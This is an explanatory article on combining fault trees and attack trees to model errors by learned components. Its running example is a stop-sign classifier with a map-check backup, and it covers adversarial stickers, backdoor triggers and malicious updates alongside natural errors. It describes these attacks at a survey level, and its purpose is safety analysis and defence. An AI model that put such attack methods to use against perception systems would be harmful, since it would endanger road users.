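# Machine-learning errors caused by chance or by attack in fault trees and attack trees

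## How fault trees, attack trees and machine-learning errors work

Fault trees and attack trees are diagrams that trace a system's failure back to its causes. Safety engineers draw fault trees for causes that arise by chance, such as a worn part or a power cut. Security engineers draw attack trees for an attacker's deliberate actions. The two look almost alike, and analysts often join them to show everything that can go wrong in one diagram. Joining them is harder when the system contains a learned component, a part that gets its behaviour from data instead of written rules. For example, the image classifier in a self-driving car can misread a stop sign because the sign looks unlike anything in its training data, or because someone stuck patches on the sign to make it fail. The wrong output may be the same in both cases, so the analyst has to decide whether the misreading is one cause or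 several.

### Fault trees

A fault tree begins with the failure under study, called the top event, and breaks it down into causes. Gates connect each event to its causes. Under an AND gate, every cause must occur for the event above to occur, while under an OR gate one is enough. The leaves of the tree are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Bell Labs introduced the method in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to Ruijters and Stoelinga's survey *Fault Tree Analysis*.

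Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, use a small example from Utrecht. An underwater camera there lets the public watch for migrating fish and ring a virtual doorbell, so that an operator opens the lock. The operator can also watch the camera directly. The top event is that the lock fails to open, and it sits above an OR gate: either the electricity fails or the alert fails. The alert fails only if the public and the operator both fail to act, so an AND gate joins those two. With E, P and O for the three basic events, the tree reduces to one logical formula:

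lock fails = E OR (P AND O)

An analyst can read the minimal cut sets from the formula. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, with none that could be left out. Here they are {E} and {P, O}, which shows that minimal cut sets can differ in size. The set {E, P} also keeps the lock shut, but it is not minimal because P is unnecessary. In a larger tree, the analyst starts at the top, replaces each gate with its inputs, multiplies out the brackets, and removes every set that contains a smaller one. A cut set with a single member deserves attention first, because that one event is enough to make the system fail.

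To calculate probabilities in a tree, analysts usually assume that the basic events are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the others. An AND gate then multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, and an OR gate takes one minus the probability that none of its inputs occurs. In an example from Ruijters and Stoelinga, an AND gate combines three causes with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, giving 0.012. An OR gate then combines that result with a fourth cause of probability 0.1, giving 1 − (0.988 × 0.9) = 0.1108. When all the probabilities are small, the sum of the minimal cut set probabilities is close to the probability of the top event. The sum can be far off when they are larger. Ten independent cut sets with probability 0.1 each add up to 1, but the true probability is about 0.65. The probabilities of the basic events come from outside the tree,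 and the result depends heavily on them, as *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) emphasizes.

Multiplying probabilities up the tree gives the wrong result when one leaf feeds several gates. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a computer with two redundant units that share a power supply. Leaving out its other parts, the computer fails if unit 1 fails AND unit 2 fails, and each unit fails if its own processor OR the power supply fails. If the processors and the power supply each fail independently with probability 0.1, each unit fails with probability 0.19, and multiplying the two gives about 0.036. But the units are not independent, because a failed power supply stops both. The minimal cut sets are {power supply} and {processor 1, processor 2}, and the correct probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, about three times as high. Engineers still call a diagram with a shared leaf a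 fault tree, but it is strictly a directed acyclic graph rather than a tree, because two branches meet again further down. Its arrows all run towards the top event and never form a loop.

Events can also be dependent in ways the tree does not show. A spare part from the same factory as the original may have the same manufacturing defect. Analysts can correct for this by adding the common cause as a separate basic event and joining it by an OR gate to each event it affects. No algorithm can find such causes from the tree alone, so experts have to look for them.

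### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced the security counterpart of fault trees. The root is an attacker's goal, and the leaves are ways of reaching it. In Schneier's example, an attacker who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for somebody to install it badly. An OR gate joins these alternatives. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires the attacker both to listen to the conversation and to get the owner to say the combination aloud, so an AND gate joins these two steps.

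The attack-tree counterpart of a minimal cut set is a minimal attack. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, give the example of a thief who wants a PIN. One minimal attack is to steal the notebook in which the victim wrote it down. The other requires both intercepting transactions and weak encryption on them. Oliveira and colleagues also complain that nobody has settled what a leaf of an attack tree stands for. Authors treat leaves as actions, subgoals, situations or events, sometimes within one tree, and one published tree has both "Hire robber having knowledge in computer security" and "Bug in a computer system" among its leaves. The attacker has to arrange the robber, whereas the bug was there already. This ambiguity matters for a learned component because its weak spots also exist before anyone exploits them.

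Attack trees can use numbers other than probabilities, such as cost or required skill. Schneier assigns a cost to each leaf and gives an OR gate the cost of its cheapest branch. In his example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner pays the employee better, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker turns to threats instead. Random failures do not shift in this way, so a better power supply does not make a processor more likely to fail. Fault trees and attack trees therefore compute OR gates by different rules, as Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) note in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, a survey of fourteen formalisms for analysing safety and security together.

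### From fault to error to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the usual vocabulary for putting chance and attack into one diagram. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. An error does not always become a failure, because redundancy may catch it or the system may never use the corrupted part of its state.

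The definition of an error does not depend on intent. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by origin and purpose, among other criteria, and treat an attack as a malicious external fault. An external fault, malicious or not, can do harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, which is an internal fault that lets the external one in. They compare an intruder who exploits a software flaw to radiation that "exploits" a lack of shielding.

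The chain repeats from level to level, because the failure of a component is a fault in the system around it. A classifier that misreads a stop sign has failed at its own task. For the vehicle, the misreading is an error, meaning a wrong internal state that leads to a failure only if nothing else corrects it. A learned component's wrong output is an error in this sense no matter who or what caused it.

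The older concepts still need some stretching to fit machine learning. For Avižienis and colleagues, a vulnerability is typically a flaw in the code, such as an unchecked buffer, which a programmer can find and repair. A trained classifier usually has no such faulty line, and it can misread a sign while every part works as designed. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Marc Zeller, an engineer at Siemens, therefore sets the older chain beside one from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise when a function is inadequate to its task even though nothing has broken. In Zeller's account, the ISO chain starts with a triggering condition and a functional insufficiency, which together produce hazardous behaviour.

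### Natural errors and attacked errors

A natural error is a wrong output that nobody tried to cause. The textbook source of natural errors is an input outside the training distribution, such as a road sign half covered by snow or one with an older design that the training images lacked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *out-of-distribution* in its glossary to cover any data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions or in a different environment. Taken literally, this includes every image a car's camera records on the road. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to the term's ambiguity and separate four meanings, from transformed versions of the training distribution to wholly synthetic data. Classifiers also make natural errors on ordinary images.

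An attacked error is a wrong output that someone deliberately caused by choosing or altering the input or the model's parameters. The best-known kind uses an adversarial example, which NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes as an input whose classification an attacker can change to a class of the attacker's choice, often with a very small alteration. For an image x with the correct label y, an attacker with full access to the model can search for the alteration δ that makes L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, where L measures how wrong the model's answer is, while keeping the size of δ below a limit ε. Without such access, the attacker can query the model and learn from its answers, or craft the input on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. The attacker may also alter the model itself, for instance by planting a hidden trigger in its parameters.

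The method works on physical objects too. NIST cites an attack that fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a road test in which researchers printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to make an object detector miss it, then drove towards it from 50 metres away. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres. A second model in the same vehicle, which outlines objects in the image, still found the sign at both distances because the researchers had tuned the pattern to fool only the detector.

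A trained network processes an input the same way whether it arose by chance or by attack. Its parameters are fixed after training, so the same image gives the same output every time. (Some designers add random noise on purpose, and rounding can differ slightly between chips, but neither is the reason a classifier misreads a sign.) The weakness resembles what Avižienis and colleagues call a "solid" fault, one that the same input activates again and again. A power supply with a failure probability of 0.1 may work today and fail tomorrow under identical conditions, but a classifier that is wrong on 1 image in 10,000 gets the same images wrong every time. The randomness comes from which images arrive.

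An error rate therefore depends on a distribution of inputs. Reliability engineers call the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. If D is the operational profile and W is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, the natural error rate is D(W), the probability that an input met in use is in W. Retraining the classifier changes W, while moving the car to another city changes D and therefore the error rate, even though the classifier is the same.

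An error can be hard to classify as natural or attacked. Suppose someone discovers that the classifier misses one particular stop sign at dusk, when the sun is behind it, and sends a vehicle there at that hour. Nobody has touched the sign, and another car might have met the same scene by accident. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a definition under which an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, not because of any special property, and allows that an attacker might start from any naturally occurring road sign. On that view, the dusk scene produces an attacked error when someone picks it to make the classifier fail, and a natural error when a driver happens on it. This distinction is useful because the operational profile fixes how often the scene turns up by chance, but not how often someone will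 pick it, which depends on that person's aims.

If a vandal sprays paint on a sign with no thought of cars or cameras, any misreading that follows is a natural error, because the vandal didn't alter the sign in order to cause it. NIST's description emphasizes changing a classification by altering a sample, so it fits the sticker attack better than the dusk scene. An analyst who preferred that description could count the dusk scene as natural, but an attacker could then raise the natural error rate at will.

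### The stop-sign example

A misread stop sign can appear at different levels in different trees. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, place it at the root of an attack tree, as the attacker's goal, and assign the model's measured error rates to some of the leaves. In a tree for the whole vehicle, it belongs lower down, because the car may have other ways to detect that it should stop.

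Take a vehicle with two such means. A classifier looks for stop signs in the camera image. A map check looks up the vehicle's position on a stored map and reports whether a stop sign belongs there. The vehicle runs the sign only if both miss it. One encounter is one approach to one stop sign, and the numbers are these:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Natural error rate: encounters in which the classifier misses the sign with nobody trying to make it | 1 in 10,000 |
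| Encounters in which someone has tampered with the sign to fool the classifier | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Attack success rate: tampered signs that the classifier misses | 1 in 2 |
| Signs that the map check misses | 1 in 100 |

All four are illustrative round figures, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and none describes a real vehicle. A realistic attack success rate would depend heavily on the test. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6%. On the commercial cars, 28 of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and vehicle had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, although certain functions failed every time. One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory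 until they have driven past it. To hide a sign, an attacker must then fool the system at every moment when it could detect the sign, so a detector that misses the sign at 25 and 20 metres may still detect it at another point in the approach. The table therefore gives rates per encounter, not per camera frame.

With these numbers, a million encounters produce about 100 natural classifier errors and an average of 0.5 errors caused by attack. If the map check fails independently of the classifier, it misses one natural error in a hundred, so chance alone leads to one run stop sign per million encounters. As in any fault tree, independence is an assumption. It could fail at roadworks, for example, where a temporary sign might be both unfamiliar to the classifier and absent from the map.

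The tree has "the vehicle runs the stop sign" at the top and an AND gate beneath it with two inputs, "the classifier misses the sign" and "the map check misses the sign". The map check's miss is a basic event with probability 0.01. At this level the only minimal cut set contains both misses. The classifier's miss is drawn as a diamond, the fault-tree symbol for an event that the analyst has not yet developed into its causes.

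## Treating the error as one event, whatever caused it

The simplest way to finish the stop-sign tree is to replace the diamond with a single basic event, "the classifier misses the sign", and give it one probability. This is a merged leaf, meaning that it covers every miss, whether snow hid the sign or someone put stickers on it.

The main argument for a merged leaf is that everything after the miss is the same, whatever caused it. The rest of the vehicle receives no report of a stop sign and no reason for its absence. If the map check also misses, the car enters the junction at the same speed and endangers the same people. Joe Weiss, an industrial control system security engineer, argues the same about accidents in general in *Malfunction or cyber attack* (Control Global, 2019). A ski lift in Gudauri, Georgia, injured 12 people in March 2018. Officials blamed the equipment, but on the same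 day researchers found the lift vendor's control systems open to the internet. When a colleague asked whether the cause was a malfunction or an attack, Weiss answered that it didn't matter. He compares the case to a 2008 blackout that began with an engineer's actions in a substation and cut power to about half of Florida for eight hours. He writes that only the engineer's motive determines whether the blackout was an accident or an attack.

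An insurance company objected that context was everything, presumably because the cause can decide who pays. Weiss also wants engineers and network security staff to look for the root cause together, to prevent the event from happening again. His claim is therefore about the impact of an incident, and it leaves open whether the same remedy works for both causes.

A second argument is that a barrier needed against chance errors, such as the map check, also works against some attacks. According to the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), designers should compare a model's level of uncertainty with the risk the system is allowed to carry. If the uncertainty is much higher, more careful engineering of the model will not close the gap, and the designers have to add an independent barrier that filters out its errors. For a large transport aircraft, regulators require that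 a critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion hours, and that no single failure disable it. If a car met ten stop signs an hour and its classifier missed 1 in 10,000, it would miss one every thousand hours on average. That is a million times the rate allowed for the aircraft, so the car needs something like the map check even if nobody tampers with a sign.

### Component fault trees

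Component fault trees come closest to this approach among the formalisms that Kolb and colleagues survey. A component fault tree divides a large fault tree into smaller ones, one for each part of the system, and connects the output events of one part to the inputs of the next. An engineer can then analyse the camera module separately and reuse its tree in another vehicle. Steiner and Liggesmeyer's *Combination of Safety and Security Analysis* adds basic events for security breaches to these trees. Kolb and colleagues observe that the resulting formalism does not distinguish attack steps from ordinary basic events, so attacks and failures can be combined freely under the same gates.

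A component fault tree can still represent a failure and an attack as two leaves, although the analysis treats them alike, whereas a merged leaf combines them into one. The advantages that Kolb and colleagues list apply to both approaches. All existing fault-tree tools continue to work, and one can reasonably ask whether the origin of a disruption matters.

Steiner and Liggesmeyer remarked that an attack is very unlikely to cause a disruption if it appears only in cut sets that also require several improbable, independent events. Kolb and colleagues reply in their survey that the same is true of any event. The probability of the top event in the stop-sign tree is the probability of the classifier's miss multiplied by 0.01, so it cannot exceed 1 in 100 even if an attacker fools the classifier every time. The analyst can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the attacker, as long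 as the map check fails independently.

### Adversarial examples as input faults

Machine-learning researchers arrived at a similar view from the study of fault tolerance, which for neural networks had mostly meant faults inside the network, such as dead neurons. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, proposed to count the input as a source of external faults, with adversarial examples as one type. They trained networks to read house numbers in street photographs, then degraded 1,000 test images with random noise, rotations, deformations and several attacks of increasing strength. For each strength they calculated how much the network's answer T still revealed about the correct label Y:

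I(T;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|T)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the answer, and H(Y|T) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In their view, a fault-tolerant network should lose this information gradually and in a similar way for every type of fault. Of their two networks, the one trained with a penalty on large parameters was slightly less accurate at first (90% against 94%) but degraded more gradually under attack.

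The method puts chance and attack on one scale, as a merged leaf requires, but their curves were far apart. The networks tolerated random noise better than any of the attacks that Galloway and colleagues plotted beside it. When an attack pushed each digit towards one particular wrong digit, accuracy fell to zero, while the information first fell and then rose to its maximum because the wrong answers had become perfectly predictable. By then the images had changed so much that they resembled the other digit. Random noise eventually destroyed both accuracy and information. These results support a common category of input faults, but they give no reason to expect a common error rate.

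Later researchers also grouped malicious and accidental causes together. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists external attacks, including adversarial inputs, alongside bad data, software faults and network trouble as causes of failure. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Perception Systems using N-version Programming and Rejuvenation*, Mendonça, Machida and Völp (2023) borrowed the idea of a Byzantine fault from distributed computing, where it means arbitrary misbehaviour of a component, malicious or not. Whatever the cause of the misbehaviour, protocols that tolerate f such components usually need at least 3f + 1 in total, so four components can tolerate one faulty one if three must agree.

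Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, applied this approach to traffic signs. Several networks classify the same sign and a voter compares their answers. Each network is healthy, compromised or non-functional, and a single event, representing attacks or failures, takes it from healthy to compromised. They trained three networks on German traffic signs, with an average error rate of 6.3%. To imitate compromised networks, they changed weights in the first layer of each one, which raised the average to 24.0%. In their model, a single network gave the right output 84.8% of the time and a majority vote of three gave it 90.3% of the time. Reloading a randomly chosen network every 300 seconds raised the figure for three networks to 95.3%. Two networks that gave no output when they disagreed reached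 96.7%, but this helps only if the vehicle can safely wait.

The model needs an average time until a network is compromised. Wen and colleagues use 1,523 seconds, based on an earlier estimate, and acknowledge that such parameters are hard to estimate and depend heavily on the scenario. They interpret the figure as the time an adversary needs to find and exploit a vulnerability, so it describes only attacks, although their event also covers failures.

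### What the single number stands for

The stop-sign tree has the opposite mismatch. Its merged leaf is labelled as covering all misses, but the leaf's probability is the natural error rate, 1 in 10,000, which leaves out misses caused by attacks. The top event therefore has the same probability as for chance alone, 1 in a million.

As the white paper on certified systems explains, the error rate on a test set approximates the true rate well if the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution that the rate describes. The rate of 1 in a million therefore assumes an operational profile without attackers.

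The analyst can correct the leaf by putting attackers into the profile. If a is the share of encounters in which someone has tampered with the sign, the probability of a miss is

(1 − a) × 0.0001 + a × 0.5

where 0.5 is the attack success rate from the first section. With a at 1 in 1,000,000, the leaf rises to 0.0001005 and the top event to 1.005 in a million, so the merged leaf was wrong by half a percent. With a at 1 in 5,000, attacks cause as many misses as chance does, and the top event doubles to about 2 in a million. Tests of the classifier can provide estimates of 0.0001 and 0.5. They can't provide a, because it depends on how many people decide to tamper with signs.

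### Objections to the merged leaf

Suppose someone publishes a sticker pattern that anyone can print, and a in the formula rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 5,000. The leaf's value doubles, although the car, the roads and the weather have not changed. Steiner and Liggesmeyer warn that such changes happen as attackers' tools become cheaper and easier to get. An analyst who sees only a merged leaf has no reason to watch for them. The work on Byzantine faults has a similar gap. Mendonça and colleagues assume that attackers compromise one module at a time. This is reasonable for many random faults, but an attacker could choose to compromise several modules at once.

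According to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), engineering guidelines treat natural disturbances as safety hazards and adversarial ones as security hazards, because an adversary exploits weaknesses on purpose. The paper still covers training against attacks as a way to make a model dependable, whatever role the adversary plays. This makes sense because the paper deals with the model rather than the whole system. Someone improving a classifier can reasonably treat all its errors as one problem, but estimating how often a vehicle will run a stop sign also requires knowing how often people attack it.

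A repair may also work against only one of the causes. In the design by Wen and colleagues, reloading a network from safe memory removes a corrupted weight, but it would not help against a sticker on a sign, because the reloaded network has the same weakness and the sticker is still there. They acknowledge that reloading works only against certain faults and attacks, and suggest loading a different model to cover more of them.

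Some repairs may reduce errors from one cause and increase errors from another. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports tests of networks that had undergone adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. Without hardware faults, these networks stayed above 89% accuracy under two standard attacks. The experimenters then simulated faulty hardware by fixing a growing share of the weights at zero. The adversarially trained networks began to lose accuracy on ordinary images at lower fault rates than normally trained ones, and the gap became noticeable once more than 20% of the weights were faulty. Such high fault rates would be unusual in a working car, so the result shows a possible risk but not how large it would be in practice. An analyst who records only the combined error rate could not separate the gain against attacks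 from the loss under hardware faults.

Even a repair without side effects can be hard to judge from a merged leaf. Suppose retraining on snowy images halves the natural error rate and leaves the attack success rate at 1 in 2. Where tampering is very rare, the probability of the top event also halves. Where 1 sign in 5,000 has been tampered with, that probability falls by only a quarter, from about 2 in a million to 1.5 in a million.

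Kolb and colleagues object more broadly that merging failures and attacks makes it impossible to study trade-offs between safety and security. Their running example is a door that may trap people in a fire if it is locked and lets a burglar walk in if it is unlocked. A component fault tree can express this conflict with a NOT gate that negates "the door is unlocked" on one branch. But both branches lead to the same top event, so the analysis does not show whether a change has reduced safety or security.

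Separating the causes does not by itself solve this problem. The survey covers fourteen formalisms, seven of which combine fault trees and attack trees. None of the fourteen adds a new construct for the interaction between safety and security or a new measure of it. Attack tree bow-ties, which extend the tree to the consequences of the top event, come closer than most because they give each cut set separate likelihood levels for safety and security. Most of the case studies were small. The journal version, *Model-Based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2023), reaches the same conclusions. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) still cites the lack of a precise model of these interactions.

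### Merged leaves and cut sets

Defenders of the merged leaf can reply that most of these objections concern numbers, which an analyst often does not have at first. At the qualitative stage, the analyst is only looking for the minimal cut sets. The stop-sign tree has one, which contains both misses, so no single event in the tree makes the vehicle run the sign, whatever the operational profile.

Dividing the leaf would often add little here. Dividing the classifier's miss into "natural miss OR attacked miss" gives the tree two cut sets instead of one, and each still has two members. If the attack takes several steps joined by an AND gate, the attack's cut set is larger. In a tree with hundreds of leaves, merging the causes keeps the list of cut sets short, and the analyst can divide the few leaves that turn out to matter.

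The reply has two weaknesses. Steiner and Liggesmeyer sort their cut sets by cause before they assign any numbers, because a set containing only attacks depends entirely on what people outside the system can and want to do. An analyst who has merged the leaves cannot sort them this way. Merging can also hide a smaller cut set. Someone who gets a malicious software update into the car could alter both the classifier and the stored map, and that single attack would make the vehicle run the sign. This one-member cut set appears only if the attack has its own leaf feeding both branches.

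## Giving chance and attack separate branches

An attack can appear as a separate cause in the list of minimal cut sets only if it has its own leaf. Most methods that combine fault trees with attack trees add that leaf in the same way. The analyst finds an event that an attacker could also cause and replaces it with an OR gate that has two branches, one for the existing causes and one for the attack.

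### Inserting the OR gate

In the stop-sign tree, a safety engineer would first develop "the classifier misses the sign" into its chance causes, such as snow on the sign or a design that the training images lacked. A security engineer then goes through the tree and asks of each event whether someone could bring it about on purpose. The classifier's miss qualifies, because stickers can cause it. An OR gate takes over the event's position and name, so nothing above it changes. The chance causes move below the gate as "natural miss", and a new event, "attacked miss", goes beside them. The tree now reads:

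vehicle runs the sign = (natural miss OR attacked miss) AND map check misses

If someone could also tamper with the stored map, the engineer repeats the step on the other side of the AND gate. Deleting the attack branches restores the safety engineer's original fault tree.

Nai Fovino, Masera and De Cian (2009), in *Integrating cyber attacks within fault trees*, formalized this mathematically. They start from a finished fault tree and a finished attack tree, and use an OR gate to join the attacker's goal to any matching event in the fault tree. A side effect of an attack can connect to the fault tree in the same way. Their example is a chemical plant that releases a toxic substance. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, a survey of more than thirty such formalisms, note that the example has no worked numbers.

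Matching a finished fault tree with a finished attack tree is hard. Steiner (2016), in *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems*, points out that a fault tree describes failures while an attack tree describes goals, and an attacker may want access to a system without wanting it to crash. The trees may also name the same event differently or use one name for different events, so someone has to go through both by hand with safety and security experts. Steiner prefers to build only the fault tree and extend it with the attacks that could cause its top event.

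Steiner tells the security expert to look mainly at places where the system meets its surroundings, since attackers can reach those most easily. For example, a laser pointer can blind the infrared range finder that a robot uses to avoid obstacles, and the robot may then drive into an obstacle or swerve around one that isn't there. A camera looking at a stop sign is the same kind of interface. Steiner considers the search worthwhile even when the fault tree already contains the event. Jamming a radio link has the same effect as random interference, so a safety engineer will have considered the loss of the link, but may have judged it too improbable to need a countermeasure, and that judgement no longer holds if somebody can cause the loss deliberately.

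In Steiner's trees, all attacks are in a separate "attacker" component, which connects to the vulnerable parts of the system. When researchers publish a new attack, the analyst adds it there and leaves the rest of the tree almost unchanged. One attack can also feed several parts, so the malicious software update can appear as a single cause of both misses.

### Two kinds of leaf

Kumar and Stoelinga introduced attack-fault trees, which separate chance from attack at the leaves. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) defines a basic component failure as one that happens without outside action, and a basic attack step as one that an outside attacker activates. Both kinds of leaf can appear under the same gates.

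These definitions fit a worn part better than a snow-covered sign, because the snow is an outside cause that nobody intended and it breaks nothing inside the classifier. Steiner's definitions have the same difficulty. He defines a "safety event" as a random fault in the system and a "security event" as one that a malicious attacker triggers from outside. He adds "or a random fault" in brackets to the second definition, which, read literally, makes the snow a security event. For a learned component, sorting the leaves by intent works better than sorting them by location. A fault leaf happens by chance, inside or outside the system, and an attack leaf needs somebody to carry it out.

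*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives an example in which one event has both kinds of cause. To rob a bank, an attacker needs a disabled alarm and an open vault. The alarm is disabled if the attacker hacks it or if the power fails, and the power may fail by accident or because of an attack. The vault is open if the attacker cracks it or if somebody forgot to close it. Three ways to disable the alarm and two ways for the vault to be open give six minimal cut sets. One consists entirely of accidents (an accidental outage and a forgotten vault), two consist entirely of attacks, and three combine an attack with an accident. If the tree had a single "power outage" leaf, the analyst could not tell whether an attacker has to cut the power or can wait for it to fail by accident.

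The OR gate is unnecessary when a leaf stands only for an attack. In *Querying Fault and Attack Trees*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) replaced a vague basic event named "Threat" in a published fault tree for a water network with an attack tree in which someone phishes for credentials and then changes the chemicals in the water. Replacing "the classifier misses the sign" in this way would be a mistake, because the tree would no longer include snow as a cause.

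The most automated version is SAFT-GT, a set of software tools that Pekaric, Groner and colleagues tried on a drone in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026). A safety expert draws the fault tree by hand and marks the events that an attacker could also cause, such as the loss of messages that steer the drone. The expert also states what an attack must achieve to cause each event. For the lost messages, this is a severe loss of availability on the computers that run the drone's software. The tools then list every software library on the running system, look up its known vulnerabilities in public databases, and build an attack tree from those that meet the condition, joining them with an OR gate if there are several. When the software changes or a new vulnerability becomes public, the tools can rebuild the attack tree.

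Such a search would not find the stickers. Vulnerability databases list flaws in particular versions of software, but the classifier's weakness is in its trained parameters. An analyst who wants the published attacks on classifiers in the tree has to collect them from research papers.

### The attack branch for a classifier

Yamaguchi and Aoki, whose attack tree has the misread stop sign at its root, start by sorting published attack methods in a table according to whether each one alters a physical object or a digital image, takes one step or many, and requires knowledge of the model's internals. They then write scenarios that fit the methods. In the sticker scenario, the attacker obtains information about the model, computes a pattern, and puts it on the sign. The pattern comes from a method called RP2 ("robust physical perturbations"), which requires full knowledge of the model. An attacker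 without this knowledge needs a different scenario, such as training a substitute model on similar data.

Each scenario has a machine-learning part and a conventional part, and both must succeed. The probability of the machine-learning part is

max over methods of (error rate × frequency)

where the error rate is the share of test images on which the method fools the classifier, and the frequency is a number between 0 and 1 for how readily attackers would use it. The conventional part is the product of the probabilities of its steps, such as getting hold of the model and reaching the sign. Multiplying the two parts gives the scenario's value, and the root is a weighted sum over the scenarios.

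Suppose the stop-sign attacker uses a method with an error rate of 0.5. Yamaguchi and Aoki give methods outside a standard software library a frequency of 0.7, and conventional steps a probability between 0.01 and 0.1. If the method is outside the library and the attack needs two conventional steps at 0.1 each, the scenario has a value of 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0035. Attacks that need full knowledge of the model get a weight of 0.1, which lowers the contribution to 0.00035. A test of the classifier could measure only the 0.5 in this calculation. Yamaguchi and Aoki's tree for road signs has 68 nodes and a root value of 5.39 in 100,000. Its error rates come from a test set of 50 images, and they chose most of the other inputs themselves. The root value has no unit of exposure, such as "per encounter" or "per year", so an analyst can't add it to a natural error rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters.

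The root value can still help developers compare defences. In a second tree, for a classifier of clothing images, it was 1.05 in 1,000. Adversarial training raised it to 1.58 in 1,000. The training stopped most attacks that rely on a substitute model, but it made the classifier more vulnerable to one method that queries the model directly, which was already the easiest route. Blocking accounts that sent too many queries cut the value to about one thirty-seventh of the original. The developers could not have learned from a single overall error rate that they should limit queries.

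### Adding probabilities or taking the largest

Yamaguchi and Aoki take the maximum over methods because they assume that an attacker picks the best one. A fault tree would combine the same alternatives by the rule for independent events, which always gives a higher value unless one of the probabilities is 0 or 1. In *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees*, Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga give a small tree whose probability is 0.455 when read as a fault tree and 0.35 when read as an attack tree. An AND gate over a leaf of 0.7 and an OR gate with leaves of 0.5 and 0.3 reproduces both results. The fault-tree rule gives the OR gate a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.65, so the whole tree has 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455. The attack-tree rule gives the OR gate 0.5, so the whole tree has 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

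The fault-tree rule suits a machine whose components all run at once, because any of them may fail and each extra component adds to the risk. The maximum suits an attacker with a limited budget who makes only one attempt, because a second, worse option then adds nothing. But not all attackers stop after one attempt. Kordy and colleagues describe work by Yager, who distinguished an attacker who tries every available action until one succeeds from an attacker who chooses the most promising action and stops. The maximum is justified only for the second kind of attacker, and the first kind should be modelled with the fault-tree rule, or a version of it that allows for dependence between the attempts.

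In the stop-sign example, adding the two branches gives 1.005 in 10,000, the same as the corrected merged leaf. Taking the maximum gives 1 in 10,000, which leaves the attack out of the result. The difference is trivial here, but it grows with tampering. If 1 sign in 5,000 has stickers, the branches are equal, and the sum is twice the maximum. The sum of two branches can never be more than twice the maximum, because the smaller branch can at most equal the larger.

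The maximum is the wrong rule for this gate because nobody chooses between snow and stickers. Snow falls whether or not a vandal is at work, and the car meets both kinds of sign. A consistent tree would therefore use the maximum, if at all, among the alternatives open to a single attacker inside the attack branch, and add the result to the natural branch's probability at the gate above. This works only if the attack branch has a probability to add.

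### The case against a probability for attacks

Tests of the classifier can estimate how often an attack succeeds, but not how often someone tries. Steiner considers even the chance of success hard to estimate for ordinary computer systems, because most companies do not publish successful attacks for fear of losing customers' trust. The probability that someone tries is harder still to estimate, because it depends on the attacker's motives and means and on how easy the system is to reach. Decoy systems that imitate vulnerable ones can record how often attackers strike, but a decoy stop sign would provide this information only for its own junction.

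Steiner's review of security metrics relies on Verendel's survey of work from 1981 to 2008. Verendel found that researchers had validated few security models in a repeatable way, and that the models usually assume independent attacks, rational attackers and security that does not change over time. Steiner more sharply criticizes Nai Fovino and colleagues for acknowledging that attack probabilities are difficult to determine and then calculating as if every event had one. Brooke and Paige, who adapted fault trees for security in 2003, reached a similar conclusion and advised analysts to use the tree to find out how a system can fail, without assigning probabilities to the events.

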